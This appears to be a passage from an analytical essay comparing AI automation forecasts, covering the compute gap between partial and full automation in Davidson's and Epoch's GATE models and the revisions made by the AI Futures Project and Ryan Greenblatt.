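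The central scenario's better record also doesn't support its gap of four OOMs, because its forecasts so far concern automation of up to about 20% of AI research, which is where the gap starts. Crox's next two forecasts, 50% of AI research by the end of 2027 and full automation by the end of 2028, do depend on the width of the gap.

### How Epoch AI's GATE model sets the gap

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a later economic model that borrows Davidson's gap. It simulates how investment in AI raises automation, how automation raises output, and how part of that output pays for more AI. In between, the share of tasks AI can perform follows a straight line:

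share = initial share + (1 − initial share) × (OOMs above the starting threshold ÷ width of the gap)

Below the threshold the share stays at its initial value, and at the end point it reaches 100%. These are the settings that determine the width:

| Setting | Default | Range |
|---|---|---|
| End point, in effective FLOP | 10^36.5 | 10^33 to 10^41 |
| Largest training run at the start of 2025 | 5 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 |
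| Initial share of tasks automated | 10% | 5% to 20% |
| Gap as a fraction of the distance from the largest run to the end point | 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.8 |

The distance from the largest run to the end point is 10.8 OOMs. The gap is 0.55 of that, or 5.9 OOMs, though the paper elsewhere gives the default fraction as 0.52, which makes the gap 5.6. Since the line starts at 10% of tasks, the part from 20% to 100% is eight ninths of the gap, or between 5.0 and 5.3 OOMs. That is about one OOM more than Davidson's best guess.

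The extra width comes from how *GATE* sets the two ends of the gap, not from new evidence about hard tasks. The end point is a rough central figure from Bio Anchors. The start point, about 10^30.5, rests on studies which suggest that AI could automate a substantial amount of work within a decade, and on the assumption that compute grows by five OOMs in that decade. At Crox's rate of 12 times a year, effective compute would grow by five OOMs in less than five years, so the same reasoning would give a much higher start point and a narrower gap.

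The range of fractions is similarly rough. The low end is based on the assumption that two OOMs could take AI from insignificance to half the economy, and the high end on the assumption that AI needs two more OOMs before its share begins to rise.

Setting the gap as a fraction also means that a bigger training run alone shrinks the gap, which shouldn't happen. If a user makes the largest training run ten times bigger and leaves the fraction alone, the gap shrinks by about half an OOM.

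The initial 10% isn't comparable with Crox's 2.5% either, because the 10% includes decades of automation by ordinary computers. *GATE* bases it partly on how much the world was spending on computing by the 2000s and partly on a study of how automation changed the task content of work between 1987 and 2017.

*GATE* improves on Davidson's scale by letting inference compute substitute for training compute. By default, two OOMs of inference replace one OOM of training, up to five OOMs of inference. A system trained with 10^34 effective FLOP instead of 10^36.5 could then perform the hardest tasks, if users were willing to pay for the extra computation on each task.

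Epoch AI warns in its documentation that *GATE*'s outputs are not Epoch's forecasts and that the model's quantitative predictions are unreliable. The model is better suited to comparing assumptions, and the straight line is one of the most important to compare.

### Two observations and four widths

Suppose that AI with 10^27 effective FLOP could do 2.5% of tasks, as Crox estimates for AI research in late 2024, and that AI with 1.4 × 10^29 could do 20%. Nobody has measured either of the second pair of figures. The compute figure assumes two years of growth at 12 times a year, and the 20% is Crox's forecast for the end of 2026.

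Between these two points, compute grows by 2.15 OOMs and the share rises eightfold, or three doublings, so the share doubles with every 0.72 OOMs of compute. If it keeps doubling at this rate, the fivefold increase from 20% to 100% takes 2.3 doublings, or about 1.7 OOMs.

Measured in percentage points, the same rise was 17.5 points over 2.15 OOMs, or 8.2 points per OOM. At that rate, the remaining 80 points would take about 9.8 OOMs. Both calculations use the same two observations, but their end points differ by a factor of more than 100 million in compute.

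The table adds two intermediate shapes. On the S-curve, the odds that AI can do a task rise by the same factor with each OOM. "Davidson's proportions" lengthens his two stretches, below and above 20%, to fit the observations, while keeping the ratio between them the same.

| How the share rises | OOMs from 20% to 100% | End point | Share one OOM past the 20% mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the same factor per OOM | 1.7 | 10^30.8 | 53% |
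| Along an S-curve (to 99%) | 5.6 | 10^34.8 | 42% |
| In Davidson's proportions | 6.2 | 10^35.3 | 33% |
| By equal points per OOM | 9.8 | 10^39.0 | 28% |

Small errors in the second observation matter too, especially for the straight line. If AI at 1.4 × 10^29 could do 10% of tasks instead of 20%, a share that rises by the same number of percentage points with each OOM would need 23 OOMs to go from 20% to 100%, while one that rises by the same factor with each OOM would need 2.5.

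Davidson and Crox disagree about the shape of the curve relating the automated share to compute. Davidson built his so that AI passes through low levels of automation quickly and high levels more slowly. His central distances work out at about 2.2 doublings of the share per OOM of compute below 20% and 0.6 above it. He chose this shape partly to let users vary the width of the gap, and said he expected the true curve to look different. Crox would start from a smoother relationship between the share and the logarithm of compute, but he kept Davidson's curve to make the results easy to compare. He found that changing it had little effect on his dates.

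The shape of the automation curve has a larger effect on the estimates for individual years. In the rerun, Davidson's curve showed AI automating about 20% of research tasks in 2025. Crox regarded this figure as an artefact of that shape and used 10% in his written scenario.

Neither extreme is very plausible. Extending the straight line back from the two observations implies that AI with less than 5 × 10^26 effective FLOP could do no paid work, but people were already using GPT-4, at about 3 × 10^25, for some of theirs. The constant factor implies a more believable share of about 0.6% for GPT-4. But it also implies that going from 50% to 100% of tasks, including the very hardest, takes no larger a factor of compute than going from 2.5% to 5%. That would be surprising, because AI does much worse on work that is hard to grade.

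An S-curve avoids both problems but represents progress as smooth. Crox accepts that real progress will be uneven and sees no good reason to build any particular jump or plateau into the model in advance. But if one missing ability holds back many tasks at once, no smooth curve fitted to the early observations would predict the eventual jump.

A third observation would help tell the shapes apart. After one more OOM, or about a year at Crox's growth rate, the share would be 53% if it rises by a constant factor and 28% if it rises by equal points. But current estimates for AI research at the leading companies run from 15% to 40%, a range as wide as the gap between the two predictions. Even a precise measurement near 50% would not show how much compute the last few tasks require. On the S-curve, going from 20% to 95% of tasks takes 4.1 OOMs, and reaching 99% takes another 1.6.

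## How forecasters have changed their estimates

Crox's rerun brought full automation forward by about ten years but did not change the width of the gap. Other forecasters have revised their dates similarly. The best-documented revisions come from the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, and Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research. They mostly changed how fast they expect AI to improve, and sometimes how much compute they think a particular milestone requires. None of their revisions includes a new estimate of the compute between 20% and 100% automation.

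### Milestones in place of percentages

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published its *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its forecasters, who include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, kept effective compute as the scale but dropped Davidson's 20% and 100% marks. They thought that trends in AI's abilities had become better evidence than the comparisons with the brain behind Davidson's end point. Their main milestones are:

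1. An automated coder can replace an AI project's whole coding staff.
2. A superhuman AI researcher also matches the best human's judgement about research, which makes all the project's human researchers obsolete.
3. A superintelligence is further above the best humans, at virtually all cognitive tasks, than the best humans are above the median professional. The model makes that lead twice as large.

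The forecasters use METR's task horizons to estimate when AI will reach the first milestone, an automated coder. They choose the horizon, at 80% success, that they think an automated coder needs, and extend the trend until models reach it. They allow for slower growth in compute and staff, AI's help with research, and the possibility that later doublings of the horizon take less compute than earlier ones.

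The required horizon is largely a guess. Kokotajlo asked whether a horizon of one month would be enough or 100 years would be needed. Using the earlier exponents for converting horizons into compute (0.694 and 0.55), those two horizons differ by 4.4 to 5.6 OOMs of compute, which is more than Davidson's whole gap.

The second milestone depends on "research taste", the ability to choose good directions and experiments and learn from the results. Once AI writes all the code, a project can prepare experiments faster than its chips can run them, so choosing the right ones matters more. Lifland first estimated that the best researchers get 3.7 times as much value from each experiment as the median researcher, and later raised this to 4. How long it takes to get from the automated coder to a superhuman AI researcher depends on how good AI's taste is at the start and how quickly it improves with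 more effective compute.

Taste also largely determines how quickly superintelligence follows. Better taste makes research more productive, which in turn improves taste, but new ideas get harder to find. With median settings and no other improvements, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes 20% longer than the last. In 38% of the simulations, each doubling takes less time than the last instead. Growing compute can keep progress going in either case.

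The results are dates and durations, and none is equivalent to Davidson's four orders of magnitude. Coding is only part of the economy's cognitive work, and an automated coder might be able to do either more or less than 20% of it. The forecasters describe their conversion from AI research ability to general ability as very rough.

### Why coding automation moved three to five years later

The December model forecast full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027*, the group's scenario from April 2025. The forecasters compared the two models using the scenario's milestone, a "superhuman coder", which is somewhat stronger than an automated coder. With Lifland's median settings and accelerating horizon growth, the date moved from January 2027 to December 2031. The table breaks down that five-year delay.

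| Change | Approximate delay | What it mainly affects |
|---|---|---|
| Updated estimates, mostly of horizon growth | 1 year | Compute needed for the milestone |
| Less help from AI before full coding automation | 2 years | Crossing speed |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year | Crossing speed |
| Limits on compute for experiments | 1 year | Crossing speed |

About four of the five years therefore come from a lower crossing speed. The old model implicitly assumed that if AI permanently doubled research productivity, algorithms would permanently improve twice as fast, which ignores diminishing returns. It also overestimated how much AI speeds up research in the years before full coding automation, partly because of a bug.

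The forecasters say that these corrections changed their views more than new evidence about AI did, so the later date is not mainly a sign that AI fell short of expectations.

### Why the dates moved earlier again

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR's newer task suite and results from models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had convinced them that AI time horizons were doubling every 4 to 4.5 months, rather than every 5.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he requires of an automated coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

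A threefold cut in task length is 0.48 OOMs. Dividing that by the two exponents gives a reduction of 0.7 to 0.9 OOMs in the effective compute needed for an automated coder. The reduction would be about one OOM or more with exponents of 0.5 or less, which the Llama comparison supports, and smaller if later doublings take less compute, as Kokotajlo expects.

Here a forecaster clearly lowered a compute threshold, but the threshold is for automating coding. If the hardest cognitive work still needs as much compute as before, the compute gap between automated coding and full automation has grown by the amount the threshold fell. The update doesn't include that conclusion. Both forecasters' median dates for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks also moved about 1.5 years earlier in the update.

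The faster doubling time probably affected the date more than the shorter requirement did. If models have an 80% horizon of one hour and need to reach three working years, or 6,000 hours, they need 12.6 doublings, which take 69 months at 5.5 months each and 50 months at four. Cutting the requirement to one year removes 1.6 doublings, which saves about six more months. Together the two changes move the date 25 months earlier. The actual revision was smaller, partly because later doublings already took less time in Kokotajlo's model.

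In December, Kokotajlo found that replacing that assumption about later doublings with steady exponential growth moved his model's forecast for an automated coder from 2029 to 2034. With steady growth and a doubling time of four months, the forecast was 2030.

### Forecasting from coding speed-ups and revenue

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added two methods that don't require anyone to choose a horizon. Its preferred method extrapolates the coding speed-up *u*, the factor by which AI speeds up engineers' work. It assumes that the gain, *u* − 1, doubles at regular intervals:

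time to automated coder = doubling time × log₂((*u* for an automated coder − 1) ÷ (*u* today − 1))

Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. Reaching the automated coder would then take 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. The table varies today's speed-up and keeps his other two estimates fixed. Its last column assumes that effective compute keeps growing by 1.13 to 1.65 OOMs a year, the range used earlier for the largest training runs.

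| Speed-up today | Basis | Months to automated coder | OOMs of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Anthropic staff survey | 13 | 1.3 to 1.8 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's median | 21 | 2.0 to 2.9 |
| 1.6 | Greenblatt, April 2026 | 25 | 2.3 to 3.4 |
| 1.04 | Low estimate from METR's follow-up trial | 44 | 4.2 to 6.1 |

The last row is too pessimistic for late 2026, since the trial used older models and probably underestimated the gain. Without that row, the distance to an automated coder still ranges from 1.3 to 3.4 OOMs. In the full model, the gain can also double faster as automation progresses, so that model can give earlier dates than this formula.

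The other new method uses revenue. The leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the forecasters guess how much revenue a company would have when it develops an automated coder. Their three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three and acknowledge they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views. Lifland had seen results from the simple speed-up method before choosing his inputs for it.

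The revenue trend also provides a check on Davidson's start point of 20% of tasks. His rough extrapolation began at 1% of tasks in 2022 and assumed that value doubles with each OOM, so reaching 20% took 4.3 OOMs. If each OOM adds eight index points, as the Llama models suggest, revenue has grown about 3.4-fold per OOM. If ability had grown as fast as revenue, AI would have reached 20% after 2.4 OOMs, at about 10^27 effective FLOP.

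The models of mid-2026 are well beyond that but have probably not reached 20%. Either the 1% estimate for 2022 was too high, or much of the revenue growth came from wider adoption. Revenue growth is therefore a poor reason to lower the start point.

One setting in the August model, the distribution of difficulty across coding tasks, resembles a gap width. AI might master most of these tasks early and need far more compute for the rest, or master nearly all of them at about the same level of compute. The present speed-up and its growth rate don't determine this distribution, so the forecasters have to assume it, just as Crox had to assume how automation rises with compute. The setting also applies only to coding. According to the update, treating training compute as a single number that determines ability "seems increasingly fraught", which is a problem for any gap measured in orders of magnitude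 of compute.

### Greenblatt's revisions

At the start of 2025, Greenblatt gave a 25% chance that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and a 50% chance by the start of 2033. After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, Greenblatt lowered these to 15% and 45%. He had thought time horizons might reach eight hours by then, but GPT-5's was less than half that.

He divided the rest of the path into stages and estimated how long each would take. If horizons doubled every 170 days, models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time after about four years. His median estimate was that automating research engineering would then take about two more years, allowing for AI's help with the research. Automating the rest of AI research would take roughly another 3 to 18 months.

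The two-year stage is a reason not to treat a one-month horizon as full automation. At 1.13 to 1.65 OOMs a year, it spans 2.3 to 3.3 OOMs, or more if AI is speeding up research by then. It could span less if growth in training compute has slowed, as Greenblatt thought likely.

By April 2026 his estimate had moved earlier. A comment under the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, evidently his, put the median for full automation of AI research in early 2031, with a 25% chance by mid-2028. The reasons given were faster progress, more acceleration from AI, and an earlier departure from steady exponential growth in horizons.

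He then moved his forecast slightly later again after thinking about it more carefully. He expected an automated coder sooner than Lifland did, but AI at the level of top experts in nearly everything later. This implies a longer interval between automating coding and automating everything else. That is close to a view about width, but he stated it in time rather than compute and said his views weren't very stable.

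In *My picture of the present in AI* (2026), Greenblatt estimated that, as of early April 2026, AI made engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic 1.6 times as fast but overall AI progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. He attributes the difference to three things: engineering is only part of the labour, research also needs compute for experiments, and some progress comes from bigger training runs and more data. At a base rate of one order of magnitude a year, a 1.2-fold speed-up would cut the time needed to cross four orders of magnitude from four years to 3.3.

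He attributes perhaps 60% to 80% of AI progress to algorithms. If AI speeds up only that part, algorithms were improving about 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast as they would have without AI. Davidson expected research to move 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast by the time AI could automate 20% of the economy's tasks. AI probably can't automate that much yet, so the speedup looks roughly in line with Davidson's model.

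The same post gives some evidence of a wide gap within software. Greenblatt thinks AI can often complete easily checked tasks that would take the best experts many months. He guesses that, in a random sample of an AI company's engineering tasks, weighted by value, AI matches the company's engineers on tasks that take about five hours. If "many months" means at least 500 working hours, the difference is a factor of 100, or 2.9 to 3.6 OOMs of compute at the usual exponents. Some of this difference reflects the special set-ups and large inference budgets that the longest tasks require.

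### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

If better AI improved algorithms fast enough, the crossing could speed up without any more chips or researchers. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this self-sustaining acceleration. In the version they test against data, it happens when the product of three numbers exceeds one:

return to research × response of research effort to better AI × response of AI ability to better algorithms > 1

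The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that both grow roughly threefold a year, so the return is about one. They also compare models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index with their training compute, and find that each additional point takes about 15% more effective compute.

With a return of one, research effort has to grow in proportion to algorithmic efficiency to keep algorithms improving at the same rate. A model that scores one point higher must therefore add at least 15% to research effort. If it adds more, progress accelerates by itself.

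To estimate what better models add, Cunningham and colleagues start from Anthropic employees' reports that Claude made them four times as productive. The index rose by 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, so a fourfold gain works out to about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which is below the threshold. The true figure is probably lower, because employees tend to overestimate their gains and human labour is only one input to research. The gains of 1.4 to 2 times in METR's wider survey would give 2% to 4% per point.

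But the threshold could be lower or higher. If algorithms improve tenfold a year, as Epoch AI's Anson Ho guesses, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, so a 9% gain would be enough. The third number implies about 15 index points per order of magnitude, but the estimate from the Llama models is eight. Using eight raises the threshold to 29%. Making both changes gives 14%, close to the original figure.

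That difference also changes the estimate of crossing speed. At 15 points per OOM, the recent trend of 14 points a year corresponds to slightly less than one OOM a year, about half the rate from the Llama comparison. The lower rate could be wrong, because in a comparison across models, gains from better algorithms can be mistaken for gains from compute.

This evidence suggests that the feedback is "probably not yet self-sustaining." But in a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Parker Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The feedback also appears to be getting stronger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

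Even a self-sustaining acceleration could be brief. Suppose a training run's cost is split equally between two processes, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient while the other stays the same. The whole run becomes only about twice as efficient, a gain of 0.3 orders of magnitude. Further progress then depends on the process that AI hasn't improved.

The acceleration might also be confined to work that is easy to check. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the "narrow" abilities that improve algorithms from the "broad" ones that raise economic output. If only the narrow abilities accelerate, AI research could speed up greatly while management or original research improves slowly. The compute needed for partial automation might then fall much more than the compute needed for full automation.

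The paper builds on more recent work by Davidson and others, some of it published by the research organisation Forethought. In later papers, Davidson, Daniel Eth, Thomas Houlden and other economists examine whether automating AI research would cause explosive progress, and how far that progress would go. These questions concern feedback and how quickly the gap between partial and full automation would be crossed, so answering them wouldn't by itself revise Davidson's 2023 estimate of how much compute the gap spans.

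### Surveys, markets and the missing width

The dates experts give in surveys depend heavily on how the question is worded. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2047 or 2116, depending on the definition. The 2047 date was for machines that outperform humans at every possible task without help. Answers also varied greatly depending on whether the survey asked for the probability of a milestone by a given year or the year in which it would reach a given probability.

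Public forecasting sites give much earlier dates. The December post also cites a combined forecast from Metaculus and Manifold that gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's August update quoted a Metaculus median of February 2033 for AGI on September 4, 2026. None of these figures is an estimate of how much compute separates partial from full automation.

Calculating the compute gap between partial and full automation from a forecaster's dates also requires the rate at which they expect compute to grow. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to automate 20% of cognitive tasks in 2028 and all of them in 2031. If compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the gap is three orders of magnitude. If AI's help with research raises the average to three orders of magnitude a year, the same dates imply a gap of nine. Most published forecasts don't include a date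 for 20%.

Subtracting one median date from another also doesn't estimate the time between the two events, because each median comes from its own distribution. According to a reader of the AI Futures Project update, Kokotajlo's medians in August were December 2028 for a superhuman AI researcher and November 2028 for AI at the level of top experts in virtually everything. Taken literally, these dates would mean that AI matches the top experts in virtually every field a month before it matches the top AI researchers.

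The forecasts also make different assumptions. Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if AI developed as fast as technically feasible, with no government slowdown. The Metaculus forecasts don't assume this, so laws, wars or public opposition could make their dates later without changing anyone's estimate of the compute required.

One survey, a METR pilot study from August 2025, does bear on how fast the gap would be crossed. Experts gave a median 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting, gave 8%. If growth tripled from one order of magnitude a year to three, a gap of four orders of magnitude would take 16 months to cross instead of four years.

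### Why the same progress moved forecasts in opposite directions

Forecasters revise their estimates by comparing what happened with what they expected. Suppose one forecaster expected horizons to double every 100 days and another expected 200. If the doubling time turns out to be 135 days, the first should move their dates later and the second earlier. Greenblatt was in the first forecaster's position in August 2025. Progress that year was faster than the historical average, but it ruled out the much larger jump he had thought plausible.

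This is also why his two probabilities fell by different amounts. A year without a large jump made automation before 2029 much less likely, but continued growth at or above the trend made it less likely that progress would soon stall, which supported his 2033 forecast.

In December, the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later, mostly because it had corrected its model. By April, new data could move the dates earlier without contradicting that correction.

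Forecasters who agree about the data can also disagree about what caused the trend. In December, Kokotajlo thought that horizons had grown faster since 2024 mainly because companies had scaled up reinforcement learning at a pace they couldn't sustain. He thought it plausible, though less likely, that the faster growth was the start of an acceleration towards unlimited horizons. The first explanation implies that many more OOMs of compute remain than the second does.

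In August 2025, Greenblatt gave a 10% to 15% chance that such an acceleration would at least double the pace of horizon growth before models could reliably do month-long tasks, and he put Kokotajlo's estimate at about 35%. Kokotajlo would rather extrapolate from high-quality trials, repeated every six months, that measure how much AI speeds up coding, but no such series exists.
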